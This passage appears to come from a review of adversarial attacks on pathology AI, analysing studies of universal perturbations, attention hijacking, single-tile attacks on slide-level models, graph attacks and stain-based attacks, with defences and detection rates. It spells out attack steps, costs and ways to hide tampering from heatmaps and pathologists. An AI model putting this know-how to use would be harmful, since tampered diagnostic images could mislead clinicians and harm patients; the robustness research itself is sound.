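Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, applied the idea to the large pretrained networks on which many newer pathology classifiers depend. They attacked the features that such a model computes, and left the classifier on top of it out of the calculation. Their objective was to minimise the cosine similarity between the features f of a clean tile and the features f′ of the same tile with the pattern added:

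cos(f, f′) = (f · f′) / (‖f‖ ‖f′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the clean features are (3, 4), attacked features of (4, 3) give 0.96, while (−4, 3) gives 0. A classifier that has learned where each tissue type lies among the clean features has little information to use when the features point in another direction. Wang and colleagues also tried the usual cross-entropy loss, which depends on the classifier's output, and found that the resulting patterns transferred less well to other models.

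They computed the main pattern on UNI2-h, a ViT, using 900 tiles of bowel tissue, 100 from each of nine tissue types. Each step went as follows:

1. Take five tiles and add the pattern to about half of each, choosing 130 of the tile's 256 blocks at random. (The pattern starts as all zeros.)
2. Run the clean and altered tiles through the model and compute the cosine similarity of their features.
3. Compute the gradient of the similarity with respect to the pattern, but ignore the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights.
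4. Shift the pattern slightly so that the similarity falls, and cut off any value beyond 20 grey levels up or down.

Ten passes through the 900 tiles took 1,800 steps and about 13 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Using up to 100,000 tiles brought no significant improvement.

Choosing random blocks in step 1, known as random masking, prevents the pattern from depending on a particular combination of blocks. Half of the pattern is missing at every step, so each part has to be effective without the rest.

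The shortcut in step 3, attention dropping, comes from *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021). A change to the image affects an attention layer's output by altering both the features of the blocks and the weights that mix them. Attention dropping treats the weights as constants and counts only the effect through the features. This makes the noise somewhat weaker against the model used for the calculation but helps it transfer, because attention patterns differ between models and noise tuned to one model's attention does little against another. In the paper's tests on everyday photographs, attention dropping raised the success rate on other models from 29.9% to 42.5%. Combined with a form of random masking, it also improved transfer from transformers to CNNs, which have no attention weights.

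The tests on pathology tiles fit this explanation. Without masking and attention dropping, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to the other models. The pattern transferred worst when only masking was left out. Larger steps had a similar effect. The damage to UNI2-h kept growing with step size, while the damage to other models peaked at a medium step size and then declined.

### Results on transformers and CNNs

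Wang and colleagues tested the pattern on 7,180 bowel tiles from 50 patients whose tissue they had not used to make it. They then added the same pattern to other collections, including LC25000 (lung and colon images) and tiles of six tumour types from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). KimiaNet and CSCO are CNNs trained for pathology, and the other models in the table are transformers.

| Model | Test tiles | Accuracy without the pattern | Accuracy with the pattern |
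|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (used to make the pattern) | Bowel | 97.37% | 12.27% |
| Virchow2 | Bowel | 97.23% | 25.52% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Bowel | 96.42% | 48.69% |
| KimiaNet (CNN) | LC25000 | 92.75% | 46.89% |
| KimiaNet (CNN) | TCGA | 87.21% | 57.51% |
| CSCO (CNN) | LC25000 | 83.14% | 20.01% |
| CSCO (CNN) | TCGA | 51.03% | 11.59% |

Random guessing among nine tissue types would be right about 11% of the time, so UNI2-h was left almost unable to tell them apart. Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath lost less, but still a lot for models whose weights and gradients the attack never used. On the TCGA tiles, the transformers lost between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points. The two CNNs lost 29.7 and 39.4 points on the same tiles, within the transformers' range, even though the pattern came from a transformer.

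When the researchers computed the pattern on several models, switching between them at random every eight steps, the damage to unseen models became broader and more even, but the damage to each model used to compute it shrank. An attacker who doesn't know which model a hospital uses would presumably accept that trade-off.

As a control, Wang and colleagues added random noise with values spread evenly between −20 and +20, and the foundation models' accuracy hardly changed. This noise was weaker than the attack because its root-mean-square size was about 11.5 grey levels, whereas many values in the computed pattern were at the limit of 20. Shuffling the pattern's own values, as Bortsova and colleagues did in their transfer experiments, would have been a fairer comparison. Still, a loss of 85 points is far too large to be explained by the difference in strength.

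The evidence for the CNNs is less complete because the researchers describe the random-noise test only for the foundation models. Some of the loss in KimiaNet and CSCO could come simply from the amount of noise. CSCO also classified the TCGA tiles poorly before the attack, while KimiaNet's developers trained it on TCGA slides, which may inflate its score there. The results show that a pattern made on a transformer can badly disrupt a CNN, but they don't show how much of the disruption depends on the pattern's design.

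Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern transfers widely because it contains small dark shapes that resemble scattered cell nuclei. Every pathology model has to learn to respond to nuclei, so false ones could interfere with all of them, CNNs included. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, for example by removing those shapes and measuring the remaining damage. The pattern also has a visible grid that follows the borders of the transformer's blocks, and a CNN has no such blocks.

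The attack pushes features away from their original positions without steering them towards a chosen class. The resulting errors are spread over many wrong classes, which differ from model to model. An attacker who wants a cancer to pass as benign would need a pattern designed for that purpose. The attack worked less well on smooth muscle than on other tissue, which the researchers attribute to the muscle's even texture.

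They also tried the method on SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides, using a noise pattern computed on the model that reads its tiles. SlideChat answered only 54.2% of all questions correctly before the attack and 49.1% after it, a far smaller loss than those on single tiles. On questions about oestrogen receptor status, which guides breast cancer treatment, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

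In all these tests, the researchers added the pattern to tiles that were already the size the models accept, and aligned it the same way each time. Someone tampering with a whole scan would have to repeat the pattern across it, and might not know where the software will cut the tiles or how it will rescale them. Wang and colleagues describe no test with a shifted or rescaled pattern, so the attack may be weaker on whole scans than in these tests.

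### Patterns for one image, one class or every image

An attacker who knows more about the target can use a more specialised pattern. Wang and colleagues compared three levels of attacker knowledge on UNI2-h, which classified 97.37% of tiles correctly without an attack. They computed noise for a single tile when the attacker had an exact copy of it, and one pattern for all tiles of a tissue type when the attacker knew only that type. The universal pattern could be used without knowing the tile or its tissue type.

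| Pattern made for | Accuracy on the tiles used to make it | Accuracy on new tiles |
|---|---|---|
| One tile | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One tissue type | 1.42% | 29.80% (same type) |
| All tiles | 14.10% | 12.27% |

Noise made for a single tile always fooled the classifier on that tile but almost never worked on others. A pattern made for one class of tiles also worked on new tiles of that class, but had little effect on other classes. Only the universal pattern was as effective on new tiles as on the tiles used to make it.

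However, the universal pattern minimised the similarity of features, while the other two maximised the classifier's loss, so the gap on new tiles does not come purely from the number of images used to compute each pattern. The number of images is still the more likely explanation, because noise from a different method that also targets features, again computed one tile at a time, left accuracy on new tiles at 89.5%.

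The middle row may be the most worrying for a hospital. Someone who wants to hide tumours needs a pattern that works on tumour tiles without affecting the results for other tissue. A class pattern comes close to that, so it would produce fewer strange results elsewhere on the slide that could arouse suspicion.

### Attempts to protect the models

Wang and colleagues tested a defence called robustness tokens, which are extra inputs that a transformer processes along with the image blocks. Developers train the tokens' values to keep the features stable under attack. The tokens barely changed accuracy on clean tiles. Under attack, they raised UNI2-h's accuracy only from 12.3% to 14.4% and lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 9.96%. Blurring the tiles removed much of the noise pattern's effect, unless the researchers had accounted for the blur when computing the pattern.

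A separate network trained to recognise attacked tiles did better. The smaller of two versions caught 99.66% of attacked tiles and passed 98.69% of clean ones, while the larger caught 99.78% and passed 99.52%. On a clean slide of 10,000 tiles, the smaller version would still raise about 131 false alarms and the larger about 48. A hospital would therefore need a rule for the whole slide, such as raising an alarm only when a large share of tiles look suspicious, which would still easily detect a pattern added to every tile.

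A detector may also fail on patterns unlike those it was trained on. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained clearly different patterns for the same CNN just by shuffling the order of the images, so an attacker has many to choose from.

### Whether transformers are the safer choice

In 2022 Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues advised developers of pathology software to use transformers rather than CNNs, because their ViT withstood attacks that badly degraded their ResNet. Four years later, one fixed pattern reduced the accuracy of a much larger transformer almost to chance. The two findings are compatible because this pattern was much stronger than the attacks the ViT withstood. If both studies used the usual scales, the strongest of the three low-strength attacks in 2022 changed each pixel value by at most 0.38 of a grey level, while the universal pattern changed it by up to 20, about 50 times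 as much. The 2022 study also supports this explanation, since its ViT had lost nearly all of its advantage over the ResNet at an ε of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels.

The studies also differ in other ways. The 2022 team trained its ViT on the diagnostic task and attacked the complete classifier one image at a time, whereas Wang and colleagues attacked frozen features with one pattern for all images. A shared pattern is normally the weaker attack at a given ε, so the difference in strength remains the most likely explanation.

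The 2022 study has no measurements between one and 20 grey levels, the range that matters most for an attacker who replaces image files. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) report one from malaria diagnosis in blood smears. They ran PGD at an ε of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, about eight grey levels, against MobileNetV3, a small CNN, and Swin-Tiny, a transformer compressed to run on portable devices. Both models fell to 0% accuracy, although the transformer had looked robust against the one-step method.

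The feature-scrambling objective also works on CNNs at this strength. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* tests it on a ResNet-50 trained on brain tumour images, minimising the same cosine similarity separately for each image. At an ε of 8/255, accuracy fell from 83.10% to 5.52%.

Transformers generally did better than ResNets in the largest comparison on pathology tiles. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, froze twelve pathology transformers and two ResNets, trained a single linear layer on each, and tested them on four collections of tiles. For pixel noise, they used gradients to find the most damaging noise at each of several strengths and averaged the AUROC across them. The ResNets were among the weakest models.

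That ranking does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had been trained on huge collections of pathology slides and the ResNets were general-purpose baselines. Some of the smaller pathology transformers also did poorly, and beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, larger models did no better. Averaging also hides where a model fails, since an AUROC of 1 over half of the series and 0 over the rest gives the same 0.5 as guessing throughout. Yajnik and colleagues don't state the range of ε, so readers can't tell from the scores at what strength the transformers' advantage ends. Two of their most robust models, UNI2 and Virchow2, belong to the same families as the models that Wang and colleagues reduced to 12.27% and 25.52%.

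A better-controlled comparison used everyday photographs. According to the review *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar capacity with the same procedure in 2021. The two were equally robust to PGD and AutoAttack, and the transformer had an advantage only on unusual images that had not been attacked. If this holds for tissue, much of the gap in the 2022 study may have come from training, even though that study included a second CNN to try to rule out pretraining as the cause.

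Other results favour CNNs. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a ViT that classified skin diseases was the most accurate model on clean images, but its accuracy under attack was 27.6%, below that of a ResNet-50 and another CNN. Adversarial training raised the ViT's accuracy under attack to 90.0%. Curl and colleagues ran the same attacks at the same five strengths on CNNs and transformers and had more success against the transformers, but none of these networks had been trained on the medical tasks. According to *AMGAA*, transformers may be more vulnerable than CNNs to Patch-Fool, an attack that concentrates its changes in a few image blocks to disrupt attention.

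*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) casts doubt on the idea that transformers owe their robustness to well-organised features. The researchers made imperceptible changes to medical images that led a transformer to give them nearly the same features as quite different images. So even if a ViT clearly separates clean tiles, as Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found theirs did, small changes may still move a tile across the gap.

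On this evidence, the 2022 advice holds for perturbations smaller than one grey level, which most attackers could not deliver through an image file. For the larger perturbations they could deliver, how developers train a network seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a CNN or a transformer.

### How visible the noise is

Wang and colleagues call their pattern visually imperceptible, but they did not test whether people could see it. A limit of 20 grey levels lets each pixel change by up to 7.8% of the range from black to white, so the difference between two neighbouring pixels can grow by as much as 40 levels. They themselves describe "clear visual perturbations" on the TCGA tiles.

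The one observer in the 2022 study began to see the noise at about 33 grey levels when it was computed on the ViT and 48 when it was computed on the ResNet. A limit of 20 is below both thresholds, which supports the claim, but nobody reported a regular grid of false nuclei in the 2022 study's noise. Curl and colleagues describe 32 grey levels as clearly visible and two as nearly imperceptible, but they did not test either.

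The pathologist who diagnosed attacked tiles for Foote and colleagues saw much fainter noise. We don't yet know whether noise of up to 20 grey levels would change a pathologist's diagnosis. False nuclei are a particular concern because pathologists judge tumours partly by the number of nuclei and how dark the nuclei are.

People may also notice tampering more easily on a whole slide than on single tiles. At the resolution of the bowel tiles, the pattern would repeat every 112 micrometres across a slide, and the grid might stand out when a pathologist zooms out, especially over fat or empty glass. A useful test would be to show several pathologists whole slides, some with the pattern and some without, on their usual screens.

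Whether the noise is visible matters less if only the software receives the altered image and the pathologist examines the original. The pathologist could then catch the error only by disagreeing with the software's result. That is easy when the software mistakes tumour for fat. But oestrogen receptor status, for example, can't be judged by eye on an ordinary stained slide, so an error in predicting it would be found only if the laboratory also ran the standard test.

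## From attacked tiles to a wrong slide-level result

A pathologist receives one result for a slide, which the software produces by combining information from thousands of tiles. The number of tiles an attacker must alter to change that result depends largely on how the software combines this information. In the kidney and stomach experiments, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues attacked every tile they used, so their results don't show how few would have been enough.

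### Averaging, maximum and attention

Early systems took the mean or the maximum of the tiles, according to *Single GPU Task Adaptation of Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), and later ones learned which tiles deserve more weight. If s₁ to s_N are the tumour scores of a slide's N tiles and S is the slide's score, the three rules are:

- Average: S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- Maximum: S = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s_N
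- Attention: S = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_Ns_N, where the weights a add up to 1

Suppose every tile scores 0.8, an attack lowers a tile's score to 0.05, and the software reports cancer when S is at least 0.5. If S is the average tile score, attacking a share q of the tiles lowers it to 0.8 − 0.75q. This is below 0.5 only when q exceeds 40%, which means at least 5,303 tiles on a slide with 13,255. Under the attention rule, attacking one tile is enough if it carries half the weight, because S is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.425.

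Under the maximum rule, causing a false alarm is easier than hiding a cancer. On a healthy slide, pushing one tile above 0.5 makes the whole slide positive. To hide a cancer, the attacker must push every tumour tile below 0.5, because a single tile left above it still makes the slide positive. If a slide has 300 tumour tiles and the attack works on each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance of hiding the cancer is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the same calculation, an attack that works on 1% of healthy tiles has about a 95% chance of causing a false alarm if the attacker tries it on 300 of them.

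In an attention model, the weights depend on the image too. *GCE-MIL* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the network computes an attention score zᵢ from each tile's features and converts the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_N))

An attacker who alters a tile can therefore change its weight as well as its content. If all 13,255 tiles have the same attention score, each has 0.0075% of the total weight. Raising one tile's score by 9.5 gives that tile about half of the total weight, because exp(9.5) is about 13,400.

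Most attention models classify a weighted average of the tiles' features rather than averaging the tiles' scores. With a linear final layer, this is equivalent to taking a weighted average of logits, which makes the attack easier because a logit, unlike a probability, has no lower limit. The scores of 0.8 and 0.05 correspond to logits of 1.39 and −2.94, so the attacked tile needs about 32% of the weight to turn the slide negative, compared with 40% when scores are averaged. If the attack lowers the tile's logit to −10, it needs only about 12%.

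### Attacking the tiles with the most attention

Yao (2022), in *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification*, tested this weakness on CLAM, a widely used attention model. CLAM takes features from a pretrained ResNet-50 and learns its attention weights from slide labels alone. A second training task uses, by default, the eight tiles with the most attention as examples of relevant tissue and the eight with the least as examples of irrelevant tissue (*CellDX AI Autopilot*, 2026).

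The model's task was to tell two lung cancers apart, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on 1,001 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Yao used a model that CLAM's developers had already trained, and measured accuracy on the slides that they had set aside for validation and testing. The attack went as follows:

1. Run the whole slide through the model and select the k tiles with the highest attention for the target class.
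2. Compute the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the pixels of those tiles, treating all other tiles as fixed.
3. Take one step of size e with the fast gradient sign method.
4. Put the altered tiles back and classify the slide again.

The slides had 13,255 tissue tiles on average. Yao altered fewer than 20 of them, at most 0.15%, and changed colour values by up to three levels on the 0-to-255 scale (e = 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale). The main experiments used ten tiles. Yao reports that the model "loses significant accuracy" but shows the accuracies before and after the attack only as bar charts, without numbers, so the loss can't be compared precisely with other studies. Still, altering ten tiles out of 13,255 could hardly have changed the result if the model had averaged across all the tiles.

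In most of the successful attacks, one or several altered tiles gained extremely high attention. Yao calls this attention hijacking. The gradient explains how it can happen. Let g be a tile's logit for the wrong subtype, G the slide's logit for it, a the tile's attention weight and z its attention score. With a linear final layer, the gradient of G with respect to the tile's pixels is

∇G = a × [∇g + (g − G) × ∇z]

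The term ∇g makes the tile look more like the wrong subtype, and the other term changes the tile's attention. If the tile already scores higher for the wrong subtype than the slide as a whole does, g − G is positive and the attack also raises the tile's attention, giving it more influence on the slide-level result. Both terms are multiplied by a, so it is more effective to start with tiles that already have a lot of attention.

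Increasing the attack strength eventually made the attack less effective, because the altered tiles lost attention. Yao takes this as a sign of some natural robustness in models of this kind, but it may instead reflect a weakness of the attack, since Yao used only the one-step method. According to the formula, the gradient lowers a tile's attention when g is smaller than G, because a tile that supports the correct subtype hinders the attack less if it has little weight. After a large step the tile may support the wrong subtype strongly, but by then it has little weight left. A large step can also take the image beyond the region where the gradient is a good guide. PGD would recompute the gradient along the way and could raise the attention again.

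Hijacked attention is also easy to detect, since a heatmap would show a few tiles with nearly all the weight. Yao therefore added a second step that moves each altered tile's attention back towards its original value. This made the changes in attention much smaller, so the heatmap no longer revealed the attack. However, with both steps set to 0.01, a colour value can change by about five levels instead of three. Yao argues that pathologists would be unlikely to find a few altered tiles on a slide, especially as they mostly work at low magnification. This is plausible, but Yao supports it with example images rather than a test with observers.

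Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, reach the opposite conclusion about attention. They trained attention-based ResNets to distinguish growth patterns of lung cancer on 143 slides, and argue that attention makes a model more robust because it gives little weight to artefacts and other uninformative tiles. This widens the margin, the gap between the slide's highest logit and the next one. The argument is reasonable for dust, blur and tissue folds, which occur regardless of the model. It doesn't hold for an attacker who can choose the tiles with the most weight or raise the weight of others. Sabouri Rad and colleagues did not run an adversarial attack.

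Their margins also describe distances between features, while an attacker changes pixels. Yao found that a small change in pixels could cause a large change in the ResNet-50's features, so a small pixel change may be enough to cross even a wide margin.

Yao's experiment still appears to be the most direct test of an attention model built on CNN features. *SCALE* (2026) also changes a slide's result by editing its high-attention tiles, but it does so to show researchers which features the classifier relies on. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the tissue until the prediction shifts. These edits visibly change the tissue, so they are not adversarial perturbations.

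### One random tile in a slide-level foundation model

Newer systems pretrain the aggregator as well as the feature extractor, so a hospital or company needs to train only a small classifier on top. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, attacked three such models, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN. None extracts tile features with a plain CNN, although CHIEF's extractor, CTransPath, includes convolutions. The results matter for CNN pipelines mainly for what they show about aggregation.

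The attackers had access to the extractor and the aggregator but knew nothing about the final classifier, not even its task. They therefore tried to maximise the mean squared difference between the slide's original and altered features. In each slide, they altered one randomly chosen tile, about 0.1% of the total, with four gradient methods. They repeated this four times on 300 slides for each of six tasks.

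The table gives each model's accuracy without an attack, followed by its lowest accuracy under any of the four methods.

| Task (number of classes) | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor status, breast (2) | 87.6% → 87.3% | 83.3% → 57.1% | 85.6% → 79.5% |
| Kidney cancer subtype (3) | 96.4% → 92.8% | 90.0% → 44.4% | 94.5% → 79.1% |
| Lung cancer subtype (2) | 93.1% → 91.6% | 93.1% → 54.5% | 96.2% → 80.9% |
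| Cancer in lymph nodes (2) | 84.3% → 51.3% | 95.3% → 45.4% | 98.3% → 41.8% |
| Brain tumour type (12) | 90.6% → 85.8% | 89.9% → 28.3% | 95.9% → 66.6% |
| IDH mutation, brain (2) | 91.1% → 89.6% | 88.6% → 51.5% | 92.0% → 82.8% |

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report losses of up to 20% in the worst cases, but the largest loss in their results is 61.7 percentage points, for PRISM on brain tumour types. The mean of all 72 reported losses is 18 points, so 20% is closer to the average loss than to the worst. They do not appear to have published a correction.

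The attack strength is also uncertain. The paper gives ε, the limit on how much each pixel can change, as 4/255, or four grey levels. But its main results for one method, on both kidney and lymph node slides, are identical to the appendix's results for 16/255, including the standard deviations. In the results listed under 4/255, the same method left TITAN 50.9% accurate on lymph node slides, compared with 42.3% in the main results, and PRISM 66.4% accurate on kidney slides, compared with 54.0%. The losses at four grey levels may therefore be somewhat smaller than those in the table, but they are still large.

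The paper also doesn't mention a small random offset, which the gradient attack needs to start. Before the attack, the difference between the original and altered features is zero, and so is its gradient. Without the offset, the one-step attack would add little more than random noise, yet this attack did the most damage to PRISM on all six tasks. Liu and colleagues don't report testing random noise of the same strength on a single tile, which would show how much of the damage came from the design of the perturbation.

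If the results hold up, a plain average can't explain them, because one tile in a thousand would have only a thousandth of the weight. The altered tile must have far more influence than an equal share, as in Yao's attention hijacking, or change how the aggregator processes other tiles. Liu and colleagues did not separate the extractor's contribution from the aggregator's.

They suggest instead that larger models are more vulnerable, since CHIEF has the fewest parameters and PRISM the most. Three models are too few to support this, because they would fall in this order one time in six even if size had no effect. The models also differ in design and training data, and on lymph node slides TITAN lost more accuracy than the larger PRISM.

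Altering more tiles reduced accuracy more than altering one tile more strongly. TITAN's accuracy on kidney slides fell from 79.7% with one altered tile to 26.8% with eight altered together. Increasing ε from 4/255 to 64/255 on a single tile lowered it only from 81.7% to 76.4%. The accuracy of CHIEF, the most robust model, fell from 94.2% on kidney slides with one altered tile to 71.5% with eight.

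An attack that ignores the aggregator may do less damage to the slide-level result. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* predicted that slide-level models would "inevitably degrade" if their tile features were distorted. The same researchers later found only a small overall loss in the slide assistant SlideChat, which was not very accurate even before the attack.

Models in this field are also changing quickly. *End-to-end multimodal pathology foundation model with clinical dialogue* (Vorontsov, Shaikovski and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM2, which was trained on 2.3 million slides. The results for the first PRISM may not apply to it.

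### Why healthy slides were easier to flip

The lymph node task was the only one on which all three models lost more than 30 points. Its slides come from Camelyon16, a public collection in which pathologists have outlined the cancer, so Liu and colleagues could tell tumour tiles from normal ones. They took slides that a model had classified correctly, chose 16 tiles at random from each and attacked those tiles one at a time. Attacks on healthy slides succeeded more often than attacks on slides with cancer.

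They attribute this to how such models learn. A slide counts as positive if any part of it contains cancer, and a metastasis may occupy only a few tiles, so the model learns to let a small amount of tumour outweigh a large amount of normal tissue. One altered tile that resembles tumour is therefore enough to make the model classify a healthy slide as positive, much as under the maximum rule. On a slide with cancer, the unaltered tumour tiles still support the correct result.

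The accuracy figures fit this explanation. About 40% of the slides in Camelyon16 contain cancer. If an attack turned every healthy slide into a false alarm and left every cancer slide correct, accuracy would fall to about 40%, close to TITAN's 41.8% under attack. With eight altered tiles, the accuracy of TITAN and PRISM was between 36% and 39%. Most of the errors on this task were probably false alarms, and that many would make the software useless.

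Altering a normal tile on a cancer slide, however, sometimes made the model call the whole slide healthy. This would be impossible under a strict maximum rule, because the tumour tiles would keep their high scores. But attention weights must add up to 1, so when a normal tile gains weight, the tumour tiles lose some. If tumour tiles with a logit of 3 hold 60% of the weight and normal tiles with a logit of −2 hold the rest, the slide's logit is 1, which means cancer. If an altered normal tile then takes half of all the weight and the others shrink in proportion, the slide's logit falls to −0.5, which means healthy, even though the altered tile's own logit is still −2.

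### Attacks on graph models

Some classifiers represent a slide as a graph, with tiles as nodes and edges connecting related tiles. In *Adversary-Robust Graph-Based Learning of WSIs*, Heidari Gheshlaghi, Aryal and colleagues (2024) attacked such models for grading prostate cancer. They used PANDA, a public collection of about 10,000 biopsy slides, and sorted the cancers into five grade groups based on the Gleason score, which describes how abnormal the glands look. They extracted features with CTransPath and linked each tile to its nearest neighbours.

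In each layer, a graph network mixes every tile's features with those of its neighbours:

H′ = σ(Â H W)

H holds the features of all tiles, Â records which tiles are linked and how strongly, W holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After two layers, an altered tile affects its neighbours' neighbours, which spreads an error but doesn't necessarily enlarge it. If every tile has eight neighbours and the mixing gives all nine tiles equal weight, each tile contributes a ninth of its features to itself and to each neighbour, so its share of the slide's average stays the same. A larger effect has to come from the nonlinear steps or from an aggregator that favours some tiles.

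Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues tried two kinds of attack. In the pixel attack, they cut the slides into tiles, altered each tile with the fast gradient sign method, rebuilt the slides and passed them through the normal pipeline. They computed the noise on a ResNet-50 trained only on everyday photographs, so the attack had to transfer to a different network. In the edge attack, they left the pixels unchanged and added or deleted links between tiles, using a gradient to estimate which changes would do the most harm.

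The percentages at the top of the table are shares of slides attacked, not shares of tiles.

| Accuracy | No attack | 10% of slides | 25% of slides | 50% of slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, altered pixels | 76.9% | 75.3% | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| Graph network, altered edges | 76.9% | 76.1% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Graph network with attention, altered pixels | 77.2% | 76.1% | 75.4% | 74.3% |
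| Graph network with attention, altered edges | 77.2% | 76.6% | 75.6% | 74.5% |
| ViT, altered pixels | 79.2% | 78.2% | 77.0% | 76.1% |

The losses look small partly because at least half of the slides were untouched. If accuracy on those slides didn't change, the graph network lost about six points on the attacked slides when half of all slides had altered pixels, but 16 points when only 10% did, although the attack on each slide was the same. A likely reason is that the researchers also trained the models on attacked slides, which would make them more robust to the noise as it became more common. They also describe the edge attack as poisoning. The figures therefore don't show how a graph model trained only on unaltered slides would perform under attack.

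These results also don't show that graphs are naturally robust, since noise computed on a network never trained on tissue images is a weak attack. An attacker would need access to the stored graph to change its edges, and software that rebuilds the edges from the slide would undo the change.

### What an attack on a whole slide costs

Attacking a slide takes less memory than its size suggests. No ordinary graphics card can hold the intermediate results for 13,255 tiles in a ResNet-50 at once, which Yao describes as a serious problem for training. But an attacker who alters ten tiles needs those results only for those ten. The attacker can store the rest as features, and even a whole slide's features take up only about 54 megabytes at 1,024 numbers per tile, the size used in *GCE-MIL*. An attacker who alters every tile can still process them one at a time, because the chain rule splits the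 gradient into a part for the aggregator and a separate part for each tile.

An attack's computing time depends on the aggregation rule. At the speed Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured for a ResNet, PGD would need 50 seconds for 20 tiles, 3.7 hours for the 5,303 tiles in the averaging example and more than nine hours for all 13,255. The one-step method would take about 18 minutes for the whole slide. Finding the tiles with the most attention requires one normal run of the classifier, which took 8.8 seconds per slide in Sabouri Rad and colleagues' system. Liu and colleagues needed about half an hour on a consumer graphics card to attack CHIEF on the kidney task, or roughly six seconds per slide if that time covers one pass through the 300 slides.

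Getting the altered tiles through the software intact is harder. Yao's changes of three colour levels are large enough to survive rounding in an 8-bit file, but an attacker who edits a JPEG-compressed slide has to compress the altered region again, which changes the perturbation. Neither Yao nor Liu and colleagues tested this. Liu and colleagues' perturbations may be fragile, since adding random noise of a single grey level to all tiles removed nearly all of their effect.

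The attacker must also predict where the software will cut the slide. If its grid is shifted by half a tile in both directions, each altered tile is split across four new tiles, each containing a quarter of its noise in the wrong position. Publicly available software such as CLAM makes the grid easier to predict, but a hospital's product may use other settings. Of these studies, only that of Heidari Gheshlaghi and colleagues rebuilt slides and cut them again, using tiles of 256 by 256 pixels both times. If the two grids also had the same starting point and magnification, the noise stayed in place, so their results are little evidence of how the attack would perform on a shifted grid.

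Some pipelines sample tiles at random, so whether they include any of a few altered tiles depends on chance. The kidney classifier drew 100 tiles at random from each slide. If someone altered 20 of a slide's 13,255 tiles, there would be only about a 14% chance that the draw included any of them, and a single altered tile among 100 would barely change the average. An attacker would have to alter a large share of the slide, which takes longer and leaves more for a pathologist or a detector to find.

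## Attacks that imitate staining, artefacts and scanner differences

Compression, rescaling or a shifted tile grid can destroy adversarial pixel noise, and a pathologist or a detector may recognise the noise as unnatural. An attacker can reduce both risks by instead changing features that already vary between laboratories, such as stain strength, focus or compression level.

### Ordinary variation and the worst case

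Stained tissue weakens the light that passes through it exponentially, so software that simulates staining usually works with optical density, OD = −log(I/I₀). I is a pixel's colour value and I₀ the value for clear glass, usually 255. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, split each pixel's density into three parts:

OD ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R

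Here s_H and s_E are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, s_R is the remaining colour not due to either dye, and each i is the amount of the corresponding component. To imitate another laboratory's staining, the software replaces the slide's dye colours or amounts with that laboratory's and converts the result back to pixel values, leaving the shapes in the tissue unchanged.

A pixel with a value of 100 has a density of 0.94. With 10% more dye, the density rises to 1.03 and the value falls to 91. That change of nine grey levels is more than 20 times the "high" attack strength in the kidney study, but a pathologist would see only a slightly darker stain. Staining varies far more between real slides. In the bowel cancer collection that Schoenpflug and colleagues used, haematoxylin intensity ranged from 0.57 to 3.10.

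A new scanner or a paler stain changes image settings such as colour and brightness independently of the network. An attacker searches the same range of settings for the combination that does the most harm. Suppose a tile has a tumour logit of 2, and six settings can each raise or lower it by 0.4. If each setting moves to a random end of its range, the logit typically changes by about 1 and the tile keeps its label. If all six lower the logit, it falls to −0.4 and the network classifies the tile as benign.

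For stain settings, the worst case is only about 2.4 times the typical one, compared with 388 times for noise on 150,528 pixel values, so an attacker gains much less from searching for it. But random settings would produce this worst case one time in 64, whereas random noise would practically never match a computed pattern, so a failure found by searching stain settings could also occur in ordinary use.

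Someone checking a slide for tampering might look for speckle, a repeating grid or colours that stained tissue doesn't have. An attack that changes the stain colour within the normal range leaves none of these signs, and a reviewer who rejected every pale slide would reject many genuine ones. The colour change is also large enough to survive rounding when the image is saved, and it doesn't depend on where the software cuts the tiles. Colour normalisation is a bigger obstacle to the attack in pipelines that still use it.

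All this assumes that the range the attacker searches is normal. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026) criticises earlier searches for using general colour settings and arbitrary limits. Its method searches stain settings and takes the limits from slides made at several hospitals.

### The Robustness Evaluation and Enhancement Toolbox

In 2022, the group behind the early attack on breast tumour tiles released a Python library that automates this search. As Foote, Asif and colleagues (2022) describe in *REET*, it can change a tile's stain, brightness, focus, compression, resolution and geometry, and it can also add ordinary adversarial noise. Yajnik and colleagues, from the same university, write the search as:

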